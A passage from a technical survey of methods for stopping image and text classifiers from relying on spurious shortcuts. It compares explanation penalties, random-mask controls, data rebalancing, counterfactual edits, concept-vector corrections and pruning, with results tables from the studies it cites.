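| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Redrawn random | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

UpDn alone scored 40.1% on the test and 84.0% in training. Human cues raised test accuracy by 8 to 9 points, and so did every other version. No difference between versions of the same method was statistically significant. Any two versions were both right or both wrong on 89–97% of the test questions, compared with 81–86% for a version and UpDn.

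Most of the gain came from yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in the training data, but "yes" is more common in the test data, so anything that makes a model less likely to answer "no" raises the score. UpDn answered 41.1% of these questions correctly. SCR reached 70.3% with human cues and 74.7% with random ones. On questions about numbers, which often require finding and counting objects, SCR scored 11.5% with human cues, below UpDn's 12.0%.

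Human cues seemed to help only on the remaining questions, where SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random cues. But UpDn already scored 47.2% on these questions, so SCR with human cues improved on it by less than a point.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to a fall of 8 to 14 points in training accuracy. They argue that a network with better grounding, meaning one that bases its answers on the relevant parts of the picture, would improve on both training and test data. That standard is too strict, because a network that gives up a shortcut can lose accuracy wherever the shortcut works. A classifier that switched from the watermark to the mouth would fall from 98% to 95% on the original photographs. The stronger evidence for their explanation is that irrelevant and random cues produced the same fall in training accuracy and rise in test accuracy.

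To test their account, the researchers designed a penalty that uses neither cues nor explanations:

loss = BCE(scores, correct answers) + λ × BCE(scores, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the label loss computed separately for each possible answer. The second term pushes every answer's score towards zero, even the correct answer's. Applying this term to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, compared with 48.2% when applying it to all of them.

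It is odd that this works. If an answer is correct for a share q of similar questions, the score that minimises the combined loss is q/(1 + λ). The penalty therefore shrinks all scores by the same factor, without changing which answer scores highest. A flexible network that reached the minimum on all questions would give the same answers as before. The gain probably comes from disturbing the network partway through fine-tuning, and the reported accuracy is from after the eighth pass.

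Human cues had some effect on the explanations. The rank correlation between explanations and human attention maps was 0.102 for HINT with human cues, about 0.05 for HINT with random cues and 0.011 for UpDn. Shrestha and colleagues also counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the highest sensitivity was among the three most relevant to people. With human cues, 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded. Both shares were higher than with irrelevant or random cues, but accuracy did not show the same difference.

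### Better heatmaps and better diagnoses

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, approached the question from the other side. They kept the masks correct, varied how training used them, and checked whether better heatmaps went with better predictions. They compared five methods:

- RRR penalises gradients outside the mask.
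- GradMask does the same, but uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.
- ActDiff makes a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises the distance between the network's internal representations of the copy and the original.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two representations apart, and trains the first network to prevent this.
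- "Masked" trains an ordinary network on the shuffled copies alone.

The first experiment used synthetic images that contained one or two crosses. The task was to tell which, and in the training images, the position of a box in one of the bottom corners revealed the answer. In the test images, the box was on the opposite side. A standard network had a test AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of images from different classes the wrong way round. All five methods prevented this, although training was unstable with RRR and GradMask and neither reached the best possible score. On these images, networks with better heatmaps also tended to predict better.

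The researchers then built two chest X-ray tasks. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two sources. In training, 90% of the unhealthy patients came from one source, and in the test the pattern was reversed. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the sources differ visibly. The second task was to detect pneumonia, which was similarly correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The masks for this task were boxes around the signs of disease.

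The next table compares AUC with overlap. Overlap is the area shared by the heatmap's brightest region and the mask, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The heatmaps are input gradients, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
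| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the heart images, the Masked networks had the highest AUC but slightly worse heatmaps than standard training. On the pneumonia images, ActDiff raised AUC by 0.48 while its heatmap overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best pneumonia heatmaps, but it only raised AUC from below chance to about chance.

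Viviano and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so a filter learned inside the mask may also respond to something outside it. A heatmap could then highlight a shoulder even though the network never learned anything from shoulders. The second is that the shortcut may also lie inside the mask, for instance if a hospital's equipment changes the look of the whole image. The heatmap would then look right while the network still used the shortcut.

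When the researchers removed the correlation from the training data, standard networks scored 0.93 on hearts and 0.76 on pneumonia. None of the methods matched those scores when trained on the biased data. On the unbiased data, ActDiff lowered the scores to 0.63 and 0.60, while GradMask left them almost unchanged.

These results separate heatmap quality from accuracy, but they do not show that the masks' content caused the gains, because the study did not test random masks, and shuffling arbitrary parts of each image might also have helped. The validation data had the same reversed correlation as the test data, so the researchers could tune each method for the shift it would face, which few real projects could do.

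*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) reports a similar result for medical images. Guidance substantially improved how well Grad-CAM located the annotated regions in all four networks tested, but its effect on classification was smaller and mixed.

### Supervision that does depend on the cues

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, reply that human cues can help if training makes better use of them. Their method adds four terms to the label loss:

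- Sufficiency: the network must answer correctly when it sees only the relevant objects.
- Uncertainty: it must give nearly equal probabilities to all answers when it sees only irrelevant objects.
- Invariance: the explanation scores of irrelevant objects should be zero, much as in RRR.
- Alignment: the explanation scores should be similar to the human scores.

Sufficiency and Uncertainty edit the input, while Invariance and Alignment penalise explanations.

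The researchers tested VisFIS on three datasets in which the common answers differ between training and test. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks. GQA has photographs with questions generated from lists of the objects in them. VQA-HAT has photographs with human attention maps. The researchers left out its yes/no and number questions, so a model could not raise its score there by answering "no" less often. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on test questions whose common answers differ from those in training.

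| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS passes the control that HINT and SCR failed. With random cues, it did worse than standard training on all three datasets.

Ying and colleagues also randomised the cues for one term at a time on CLEVR-XAI. The largest drop in accuracy, from 43.8% to 36.7%, came with random cues for Sufficiency, a term that edits the input. Accuracy fell to 39.6% with random cues for Alignment and to 41.9% for Uncertainty. With random cues for Invariance, the term most like RRR, it was 44.2%, so that term worked no better with correct cues than with random ones.

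The strongest evidence for an explanation penalty comes from Alignment, which on its own raised accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%, the largest gain from any single term. The random-cue result is harder to interpret because wrong cues can lower accuracy. With random Alignment cues, VisFIS fell from 43.8% to 39.6%, below the 41.5% that Sufficiency and Uncertainty reached without Alignment. Some of the drop was therefore probably harm from the wrong cues, rather than the loss of correct ones. Testing Alignment alone with random cues would separate the two effects, but the study didn't do this.

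Human cues also account for only part of Sufficiency's gain. With human cues, this term alone raised accuracy by 4.1 points. Hiding a new random selection of objects at each step raised it by 2.3 points.

According to Ying and colleagues, an explanation's agreement with people matters only when the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network uses. They tested faithfulness by keeping or removing the highest-scoring objects and measuring the change in the network's confidence. For the most faithful explanations, the network answered correctly about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed best with people and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. For unfaithful explanations, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy.

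They note that this pattern need not be causal, and one of their results fits it poorly. The full method had the highest accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, but its explanations had an average rank correlation of 0.23 with the human scores, compared with 0.29 for standard training. Their measures of correct reasoning also didn't help predict which networks would do well after the answers changed, once they knew each network's accuracy on familiar data. Ferreira and colleagues also found that agreement with human marks did not predict accuracy on new film reviews.

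### Incomplete inputs and weak tests

The networks in these studies receive only the objects that a detector has found, and the detector can miss the object a question is about. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that only 30% of its GQA training questions came with all the relevant information. Researchers had also matched human cues to detected objects by location alone, so more than half of the objects they marked as relevant were irrelevant.

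Reich and Schultz repaired the training inputs by adding missing objects and correcting wrong descriptions. They then compared cues matched by location with cues matched by both location and content. The table gives accuracy after a change in the common answers, on test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant.

| Training inputs and cues | No added method | HINT | SCR | VisFIS |
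|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, location | 55.9 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Repaired inputs, location | 62.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| Repaired inputs, location and content | 62.5 | 64.2 | 64.3 | 68.8 |

This comparison of good cues with poorer ones is a milder form of the random-mask control. All three methods did better with the good cues, but by less than one point for HINT and SCR. Repairing the inputs raised accuracy by 6.6 points without any cues, slightly more than the 6.3 points that VisFIS then added. On VQA-HAT, where the annotations are sparser, the repairs did not consistently help.

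The same researchers also criticise the tests. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) argues that a correct answer should require both correct reasoning and reliance on the relevant parts of the picture. If a network can answer correctly without using those parts, its grounding can improve without raising the score, and the score can rise for other reasons.

Their measurements suggest that this is common. On a version of GQA with changed answers, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but two thirds of those answers were badly grounded. On VQA-CPv2, it gave correct but badly grounded answers to 36.2% of the questions and correct, well-grounded answers to 14.2%. The equal scores that Shrestha and colleagues found on VQA-CPv2 therefore do not prove that human cues had no effect on where the network looks, but they do mean that the cues cannot be credited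 with the 8-point gain.

Reich and Schultz built a stricter test called GQA-AUG. They kept each question but changed the relevant object in the network's input, for example from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer changed too. UpDn scored 16.3%, and a rule-based system designed to look up the answer scored 81.2%. After training on repaired inputs, without an explanation penalty, UpDn reached 64.4%, and it gave correct but badly grounded answers to only 2.9% of the questions. GQA-AUG would be a good test for comparing HINT, SCR and VisFIS with human and random cues.

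### Controls in studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) tuned the attention weights of a vision transformer, a type of image network, on maps of where people had looked in photographs. As a control, he tuned a second copy on the same maps shuffled so that they were assigned to the wrong photographs. The correct maps brought the network's attention closer to human gaze than the shuffled ones did, on all five measures. But the network tuned on the correct maps classified images about as accurately as the original, including corrupted images and photographs from an unfamiliar source. There was no planted shortcut, so the experiment does not show whether the maps could have helped to remove one.

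*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) includes two controls for a model that handles images and text, one with gaze records shuffled across examples and one without human gaze. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), language models improved at classification even when the written explanations in their training data were random words, possibly because the words acted as noise. Random words linked to the correct label worked better than words drawn from a dictionary, so content mattered to some extent.

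Other studies compare kinds of guidance but don't compare correct masks with random ones. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) compares a variant without guidance with variants that use masks from different sources. Guidance improved performance, and masks that the system learned during training worked best. This suggests mask quality matters, but some of the gain over no guidance could still come from regularisation.

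Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the four VisFIS terms separately on planted shortcuts. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and made a coloured square, the background type or a colour cast predict the label. They measured accuracy on images where the shortcut was assigned at random. Sufficiency raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. Invariance and Alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they moved up to 14 points more of the heatmap's total importance onto the clothing.

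The researchers also showed the networks the clothing alone and the shortcut alone. Sufficiency most reliably shifted the networks towards the clothing, except with the colour cast, which a mask cannot separate from the object. They chose the strength of each term by the networks' accuracy on images with random shortcuts, so even the 1.6 points may be an overestimate. This result is less favourable to Alignment than the CLEVR-XAI result.

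### What a paper must show

Researchers can credit a gain to the content of the masks only if correct masks beat both standard training and random masks. Beating random masks alone is not enough, because random masks can make a model worse, as they did in VisFIS. The random masks should cover as much of the image as the correct ones, and researchers should tune the penalty's strength separately for each. The comparison should also include a penalty that uses no masks, tuned with equal care.

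More evidence is needed to show that correcting the explanations caused the improvement. Sufficiency and the perturbation methods of Heo and colleagues use human masks without computing an explanation. If one of them achieves the same gain with the same masks, the masks were useful but the explanation was unnecessary. A method with several terms needs a separate control for each. Otherwise, a gain that came from editing the input may be attributed to the explanation penalty.

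The test must also be one that a network cannot pass just by, for example, answering "no" less often. Accuracy on the training data, on ordinary test data, and for each group or answer type would reveal this. Finally, the paper should change the shortcut in the test inputs and show that this affects predictions less after training with correct masks than with random ones. HINT and SCR fail the first comparison. VisFIS as a whole passes it, but the evidence that its explanation terms were needed comes mainly from Alignment, which had a much smaller effect on the planted shortcuts.

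## Does suppressing one shortcut lead the model to another?

Most of the experiments so far involved a single planted shortcut. Real photographs often contain several features that correlate with the label, and a method that suppresses one leaves the others available to the model.

### Two shortcuts and a weaker core feature

Suppose every smiling face in the training set has a bold watermark and a warm tint, and no unsmiling face has either. A linear model receives three signals: the watermark with strength 3, the tint with strength 2 and the mouth with strength 1. Each signal is positive when it indicates a smile and negative when it doesn't. Training favours small weights, so each signal gets a weight proportional to its strength. Its contribution to the score is its weight times its strength, so the three signals contribute in the ratio 9:4:1.

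A developer then removes the watermark's influence, either by adding a penalty that forces its weight to zero or by changing the data so that bold watermarks are equally common in both classes. Training can increase the other two weights until the score is as large as before, so the label loss doesn't have to rise. But the tint now supplies 80% of the score instead of 29%, and the mouth supplies 20%.

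The table adds up the contributions, counting those that point to the wrong answer as negative. A positive total means the model is right.

| Photographs | No correction | Watermark corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 |
| Only the tint misleads | 9 − 4 + 1 = 6 | −4 + 1 = −3 | 1 |
| Only the watermark misleads | −9 + 4 + 1 = −4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 |
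| Both mislead | −9 − 4 + 1 = −12 | −4 + 1 = −3 | 1 |

Correcting the watermark fixes one group and breaks another, and worst-group accuracy stays at 0%.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves that linear models of this kind follow the same additive rule for any number of shortcuts. Correcting one more shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy for some groups. Developers only need to correct enough shortcuts for the core feature to outweigh the remaining shortcuts combined.

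A second version of the rule covers features that sometimes disagree with the label. If a feature agrees with the label in a share u of the training examples, its contribution is log(u / (1 − u)). With shares of 95% for the mouth, 98% for the watermark and 90% for the tint, the contributions are 2.9, 3.9 and 2.2. Correcting the watermark is enough, because the mouth's 2.9 then outweighs the tint's 2.2. Correcting only the tint does harm, because the model then misclassifies photographs in which only the watermark is misleading (2.9 − 3.9 = −1.0), which it previously got right (2.9 − 3.9 + 2.2 = 1.2).

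In this second version, which assumes that the features' errors are independent, the watermark's weight never changes. The model used to classify those photographs correctly because the tint and the mouth together outweighed the watermark, and the correction removed the tint's contribution. So a group's accuracy can fall even when the model relies on the remaining shortcut no more than before.

### Correcting one of two shortcuts

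Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to measure whether suppressing one shortcut leads a model to rely on another. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, in the same proportions. The two correlations are independent, so neither the background nor the object matches the car in only 0.25% of the images, or 20 of 8,000.

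The researchers trained networks with group labels for one shortcut or both. The table shows accuracy in per cent on images distributed like the training set, followed by the change in percentage points when the background, the object or both are misleading.

| Method | Labels used | Accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
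| Group DRO | background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| DFR | background | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| DFR | object | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
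| DFR | both | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

With labels for only one shortcut, all three data-centric methods did worse than standard training when the other shortcut was misleading. Across these and a fourth method the researchers tested, accuracy dropped 1.2 to 3.9 times as much as with standard training. Labels for both shortcuts prevented this, but subsampling then kept only 80 of the 8,000 images, because the smallest groups have 10 images each, and accuracy on familiar data fell to 71.1%.

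Li and colleagues conclude that the methods amplified reliance on the unlabelled shortcut, but their figures fit the loss of the object's help at least as well. The standard network correctly classified about 82% of the images where only the background was misleading, and 28% of those where the object was misleading too. After subsampling by object, these figures were 33% and 31%. The object no longer made much difference, so the images it had helped the network classify became about as hard as those where both features were misleading. Subsampling by object also left only 800 images from which to learn the cars themselves. Accuracy on images where both features were misleading rose every time, as Alavi's theorem predicts for the worst group.

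JTT corrected whichever shortcut its preliminary network had learned. After one pass through the data, a standard network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When the preliminary network trained for one pass, JTT reduced the accuracy drop from misleading backgrounds to 8.1 points but increased the drop from misleading objects to 13.3. When it trained for two, the drops were 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects.

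Some methods that use no information about shortcuts also increased reliance on one of them. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, nearly tripled the drop for misleading backgrounds, to 45.0 points. Three methods worsened neither drop. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, and DebiAN, which infers shortcut labels during training, brought only small improvements. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, helped almost only with the object.

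The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, had the best overall result. For each known shortcut, it makes edited copies of the training images, for example with the backgrounds swapped between the classes. It trains a separate last layer on each kind of copy. Another classifier estimates which kind a new image resembles and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both.

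### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Their test set, ImageNet-W, adds a similar watermark to every validation image. With the watermark added, ResNet-50, a common image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4% accuracy overall, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

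They then tested twelve existing methods on reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds. Each did worse than standard training on at least one measure, though many of the differences were tiny. Adding random watermarks to the training images cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-W from 25.4 to 5.8 points and raised the measure of background reliance only from 5.19 to 5.34. After training on restyled images, which targets texture, the watermark raised carton accuracy by 36 points rather than 30. That is a difference of three images, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

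### More than two shortcuts

Alavi planted four shortcuts in photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. To correct a shortcut, Alavi trained the model on copies of the photographs in which that shortcut's value was random. Correcting all four raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%. But while some shortcuts remained uncorrected, a group's accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the shortcut being corrected pointed to the right answer and another still pointed to the wrong one. With eight planted shortcuts, correcting only four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the uncorrected shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer.

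Tests can also miss shortcuts when a model uses several at once. If eight features all support the same answer, changing one rarely changes the answer, because the other seven still support it. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts. Measuring the change in the model's internal score revealed all eight. An unchanged answer after a single edit is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the edited feature.

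Editing both shortcuts in UrbanCars gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for DFR and 80.5% for Group DRO. These edits were exact, because the images consist of separate parts that a program can swap. With edits from an image generator, worst-group accuracy was 72.0%, mainly because many edits failed to change the shortcut. Edits that damage the core feature can also lower accuracy. In a version of Waterbirds with added watermarks, correcting only the background gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. When 5% of the edits also swapped the bird for one of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%.

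A dataset with one planted shortcut can contain another. Most birds in the Waterbirds training set are landbirds, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that this imbalance acted as a second shortcut. The paper's measure of how easily a network learns a feature could not detect the shortcut that the network learned later.

### Edits that make valid features look spurious

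When people create counterfactual examples by editing existing ones to change the label, every feature they leave alone appears equally often with each label. That includes shortcuts nobody has noticed, but also valid features. In smile detection, for example, the eyes help show whether someone is smiling. If editors redraw only the mouths, the eyes stop predicting the label, and training no longer encourages the model to use them.

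*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) proves that such incomplete edits can be worse than none. The proof uses a linear model in which the core and spurious features are equally informative overall. If the edited core features carry less than about 77% of the core signal, the model ends up further from the ideal one than if it had trained without edited examples.

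They then tested this on pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first. For example, if the first sentence mentions two children eating pizza, an editor can turn "the two children are eating" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". The researchers sorted the edits by type and trained language models on 700 original pairs plus 700 edited ones of a single type. For comparison, they trained another model on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

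A model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new edits of that type, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary pairs. But it did worse than that model on edits that replaced words (67.8% vs. 75.2%) and edits that changed a negation (55.0% vs. 69.3%). Models trained on replaced phrases, a broader type of edit, did better on other types. On a second dataset, of yes/no questions about a passage, training on replaced words improved accuracy on types of edit the model had not seen, such as changed quantities (from 61.0% to 70.8%).

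Mixing more types of edit improved accuracy on sentence pairs from other sources, even with the same number of examples. But the edited data helped only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. RoBERTa, the stronger of two language models, scored 70.0% on these other sources after training on edited data and 73.8% after ordinary data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

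The edits also strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, so that sentences with words such as "not" were contradictions even more often than in the original data. When the second sentence of a pair contained a negation but did not contradict the first, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

### Removing a concept from every image

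Methods that act on concept vectors can damage useful features in another way. Some of them change the network's activations when it is used, without any retraining. A method called P-ClArC replaces each image's activation along the artefact's direction with the average for images without the artefact:

a ← a − v vᵀ (a − z̄)

Here a is the activation, v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average activation of clean images. The method assumes that every other concept lies at right angles to v. Suppose instead that v, the watermark's direction, is (1, 0) and the mouth's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and that later layers detect a smile by measuring the activation along the mouth's direction. If z̄ is zero, the correction turns a smile's activation of (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). The measured value falls from 1 to 0.64, even in photographs without a watermark.

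Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, found such overlap in a skin-lesion classifier. The direction for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. They therefore proposed a conditional version, R-ClArC. Depending on the variant, it applies the correction to an image only if the network predicts a class associated with the artefact, only if a detector finds the artefact in the image, or only if both conditions hold.

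The table shows percentage accuracy on ISIC images without artefacts, after the model was corrected for reflections, plasters and skin markers. R-ClArC required both conditions here.

| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

The damage can be much greater when there are many artefacts. On computer-generated birds with ten artefacts, P-ClArC lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, while R-ClArC left it unchanged.

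R-ClArC's condition can also prevent a needed correction. When Bareeva and colleagues added reflections to every skin image, VGG16's accuracy was 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with P-ClArC and 27.4% with R-ClArC. With the other two networks, R-ClArC did better than P-ClArC. Even a correctly triggered correction removes any useful signal that shares the artefact's direction.

### Shortcuts that explanations never revealed

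A developer who downloads a trained network may have no images that contain its shortcut. If the network learned to recognise horses by a copyright notice, its explanations look sensible on images of horses without one. The developer therefore can't mark the notice with a mask or rebalance the images with and without it.

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, propose weakening whatever the developer's own images do not activate. Their method, EGEM, starts from two goals: keep the explanations on these images the same, and make the network as insensitive as possible to everything else. With some simplifying assumptions, this reduces to multiplying the activation aᵢ of each neuron by

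cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ),

where E[aᵢ²] is its average squared activation on the available images. With λ = 0.1, a neuron with an average of 1 keeps 91% of its activation, and one with an average of 0.001 keeps 1%. The simplified rule no longer requires any explanations. Because one neuron often serves several purposes, a second version, PCA-EGEM, applies the same rule to the main directions in which the activations vary.

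The researchers tested this by pasting known artefacts onto all the test images. On handwritten digits, where 70% of the training eights had a small mark in the corner, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy, while the pruned network lost almost none. On skin lesions with coloured patches, no method removed the effect completely, but only PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on patched images by more than 10 points. Retraining the whole network on clean images barely changed accuracy on patched images, because training on images without patches doesn't penalise the network for using them.

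Pruning did not help with a grey frame that ImageNet networks associate with mountain bikes. The frame had only a small effect, and pruning lost more accuracy than it recovered. Stronger pruning eventually removes valid features along with shortcuts if both are rare in the available images. The right strength is also hard to choose without images of the artefact. Linhardt and colleagues used the strongest pruning that lost at most 5% of validation accuracy. Pruning can only reduce the network's sensitivity, so unlike retraining, it cannot introduce a new shortcut. But it will keep a shortcut that is common in the developer's images.

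### Does either remedy cope better?

Neither family of methods has been shown to avoid this problem better than the other. Data-centric methods clearly can shift a model from one shortcut to another, but neither Li and colleagues nor Alavi tested an explanation penalty. The arithmetic in the two-shortcut example gives no reason to expect a penalty on one feature to do better. Ross and colleagues' series of models depends on such a shift, since each new model must learn a rule that the earlier ones did not use.

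Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, tested a method related to explanation penalties on several shortcuts at once. It guides a network's attention, but towards the attention of another network rather than towards human masks:

1. Train a source network with an extra loss that penalises confident errors.
2. Train a second network of the same design to match both the labels and the source network's probabilities.
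3. Hide a random 10–20% of the second network's attention positions, and penalise differences from the source network's attention at the remaining ones.

The researchers took photographs whose backgrounds helped predict the class and added watermarks that revealed it. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the test images had random backgrounds, random watermarks or both.

| Method | Random background | Random watermark | Both random |
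|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.1 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| JTT | 77.3 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Source network alone | 79.5 | 80.7 | 77.9 |
| MiMu | 80.2 | 80.4 | 78.7 |

MiMu improved on standard training in all three tests, so it did not replace one shortcut with the other. But the source network, which has no attention penalty, already showed most of the improvement.

On text, MiMu reduced one kind of error but increased another. The task was to recognise duplicate questions, and the test pairs shared most of their words whether or not they were duplicates. Accuracy on non-duplicates rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, while accuracy on duplicates fell from 85.2% to 69.8%. A reweighting method that used prior knowledge of the word-overlap shortcut raised both, to 50.6% on non-duplicates and 89.2% on duplicates.

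Masks may have an advantage when there are many shortcuts. In UrbanCars, a single mask over everything except the car would cover both the background and the object, along with any unnoticed shortcut outside the car. Balancing the same two shortcuts requires eight groups, and each additional two-valued shortcut doubles that number. The mask would not help with a tint that also covers the car, but balancing or editing could correct it.

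## What must be known about the shortcut before each remedy can be used?

The remedies differ in what knowledge they need, how much of it they need, and how they fail when it is wrong. For example, masking everything except the car requires knowing where the car is, and balancing the backgrounds requires noticing that they matter and labeling them. In the table, "vision-language model" means a network that handles both images and text.

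| Remedy | What someone must supply | For how many examples | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR and similar penalties | Masks | As few as 1% of the training images | The penalty misses the shortcut or suppresses the core feature |
| RR-ClArC, P-ClArC | Yes/no labels for the shortcut | A representative sample, with both answers in at least one class | The concept vector points elsewhere, so the correction misses the shortcut or removes something useful |
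| Subsampling, group reweighting, Group DRO | Group labels | Every training image | The shortcut still predicts the label after balancing |
| DFR | Group labels | A small set that contains every group | The last layer learns the shortcut again |
| JTT | Group labels | The validation set | The developer may choose settings that leave the shortcut in place |
| Rewriting by people | Editors who can change the core feature | Every example they rewrite | Valid features that they leave alone look spurious |
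| CFKD | A reviewer who can classify edited images | Every edited image | Images with wrong labels enter the training set |
| Masks from a vision-language model | A phrase or a description of each class | None individually | The penalty falls on the wrong region |
| Pruning (PCA-EGEM) | Images without the shortcut | A sample of ordinary images | Pruning keeps any shortcut that is common in them |

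The amount of annotation work also depends on whether the shortcut stays in the same place. The watermark is always in the same corner, so one rectangle can serve as the mask for all 1,000 photographs, while group labels require a yes/no answer for each one. Coloured patches on skin images vary in position, so noting that an image has a patch is quicker than outlining it.

CFKD requires a lot of work from its reviewer. Delzer and Bender generated four edits for each of their 1,000 training and validation images, so a human reviewer would have had to judge 4,000 images. They instead used a network trained on balanced data, which a real project would probably not have.

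### When the shortcut always agrees with the label

Suppose that all 500 smiling faces have a bold watermark and all 500 unsmiling faces have a faint one. One network uses only the watermark, another uses only the mouth, and both give the correct answer with the same confidence for every photograph. For any weights w_i,

Σ w_i × loss(watermark network, photograph i) = Σ w_i × loss(mouth network, photograph i).

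Reweighting therefore cannot favour the mouth over the watermark. The two groups where a network relying on the watermark would make errors are empty, so Group DRO has no loss there to upweight. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no images, and DFR has no balanced set to retrain on. Once JTT's preliminary network has learned the watermark, it makes no training errors for JTT to upweight.

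Concept vectors also fail, because the average difference between images with bold and faint watermarks is now also the average difference between smiling and unsmiling faces. A penalty on that direction would suppress the smile as well. A developer could avoid this by adding watermarks to copies of the photographs, much as Corbetta and colleagues pasted microaneurysms onto images of retinas.

A mask breaks the tie between the watermark network and the mouth network because the penalty is positive for the first and zero for the second. Edited examples, such as those from CFKD, break it by adding examples to the empty groups. Loopholes in gradient penalties are more dangerous with masks, because a network can satisfy the penalty and still use the watermark without any training image raising its label loss.

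### Two phrases instead of masks

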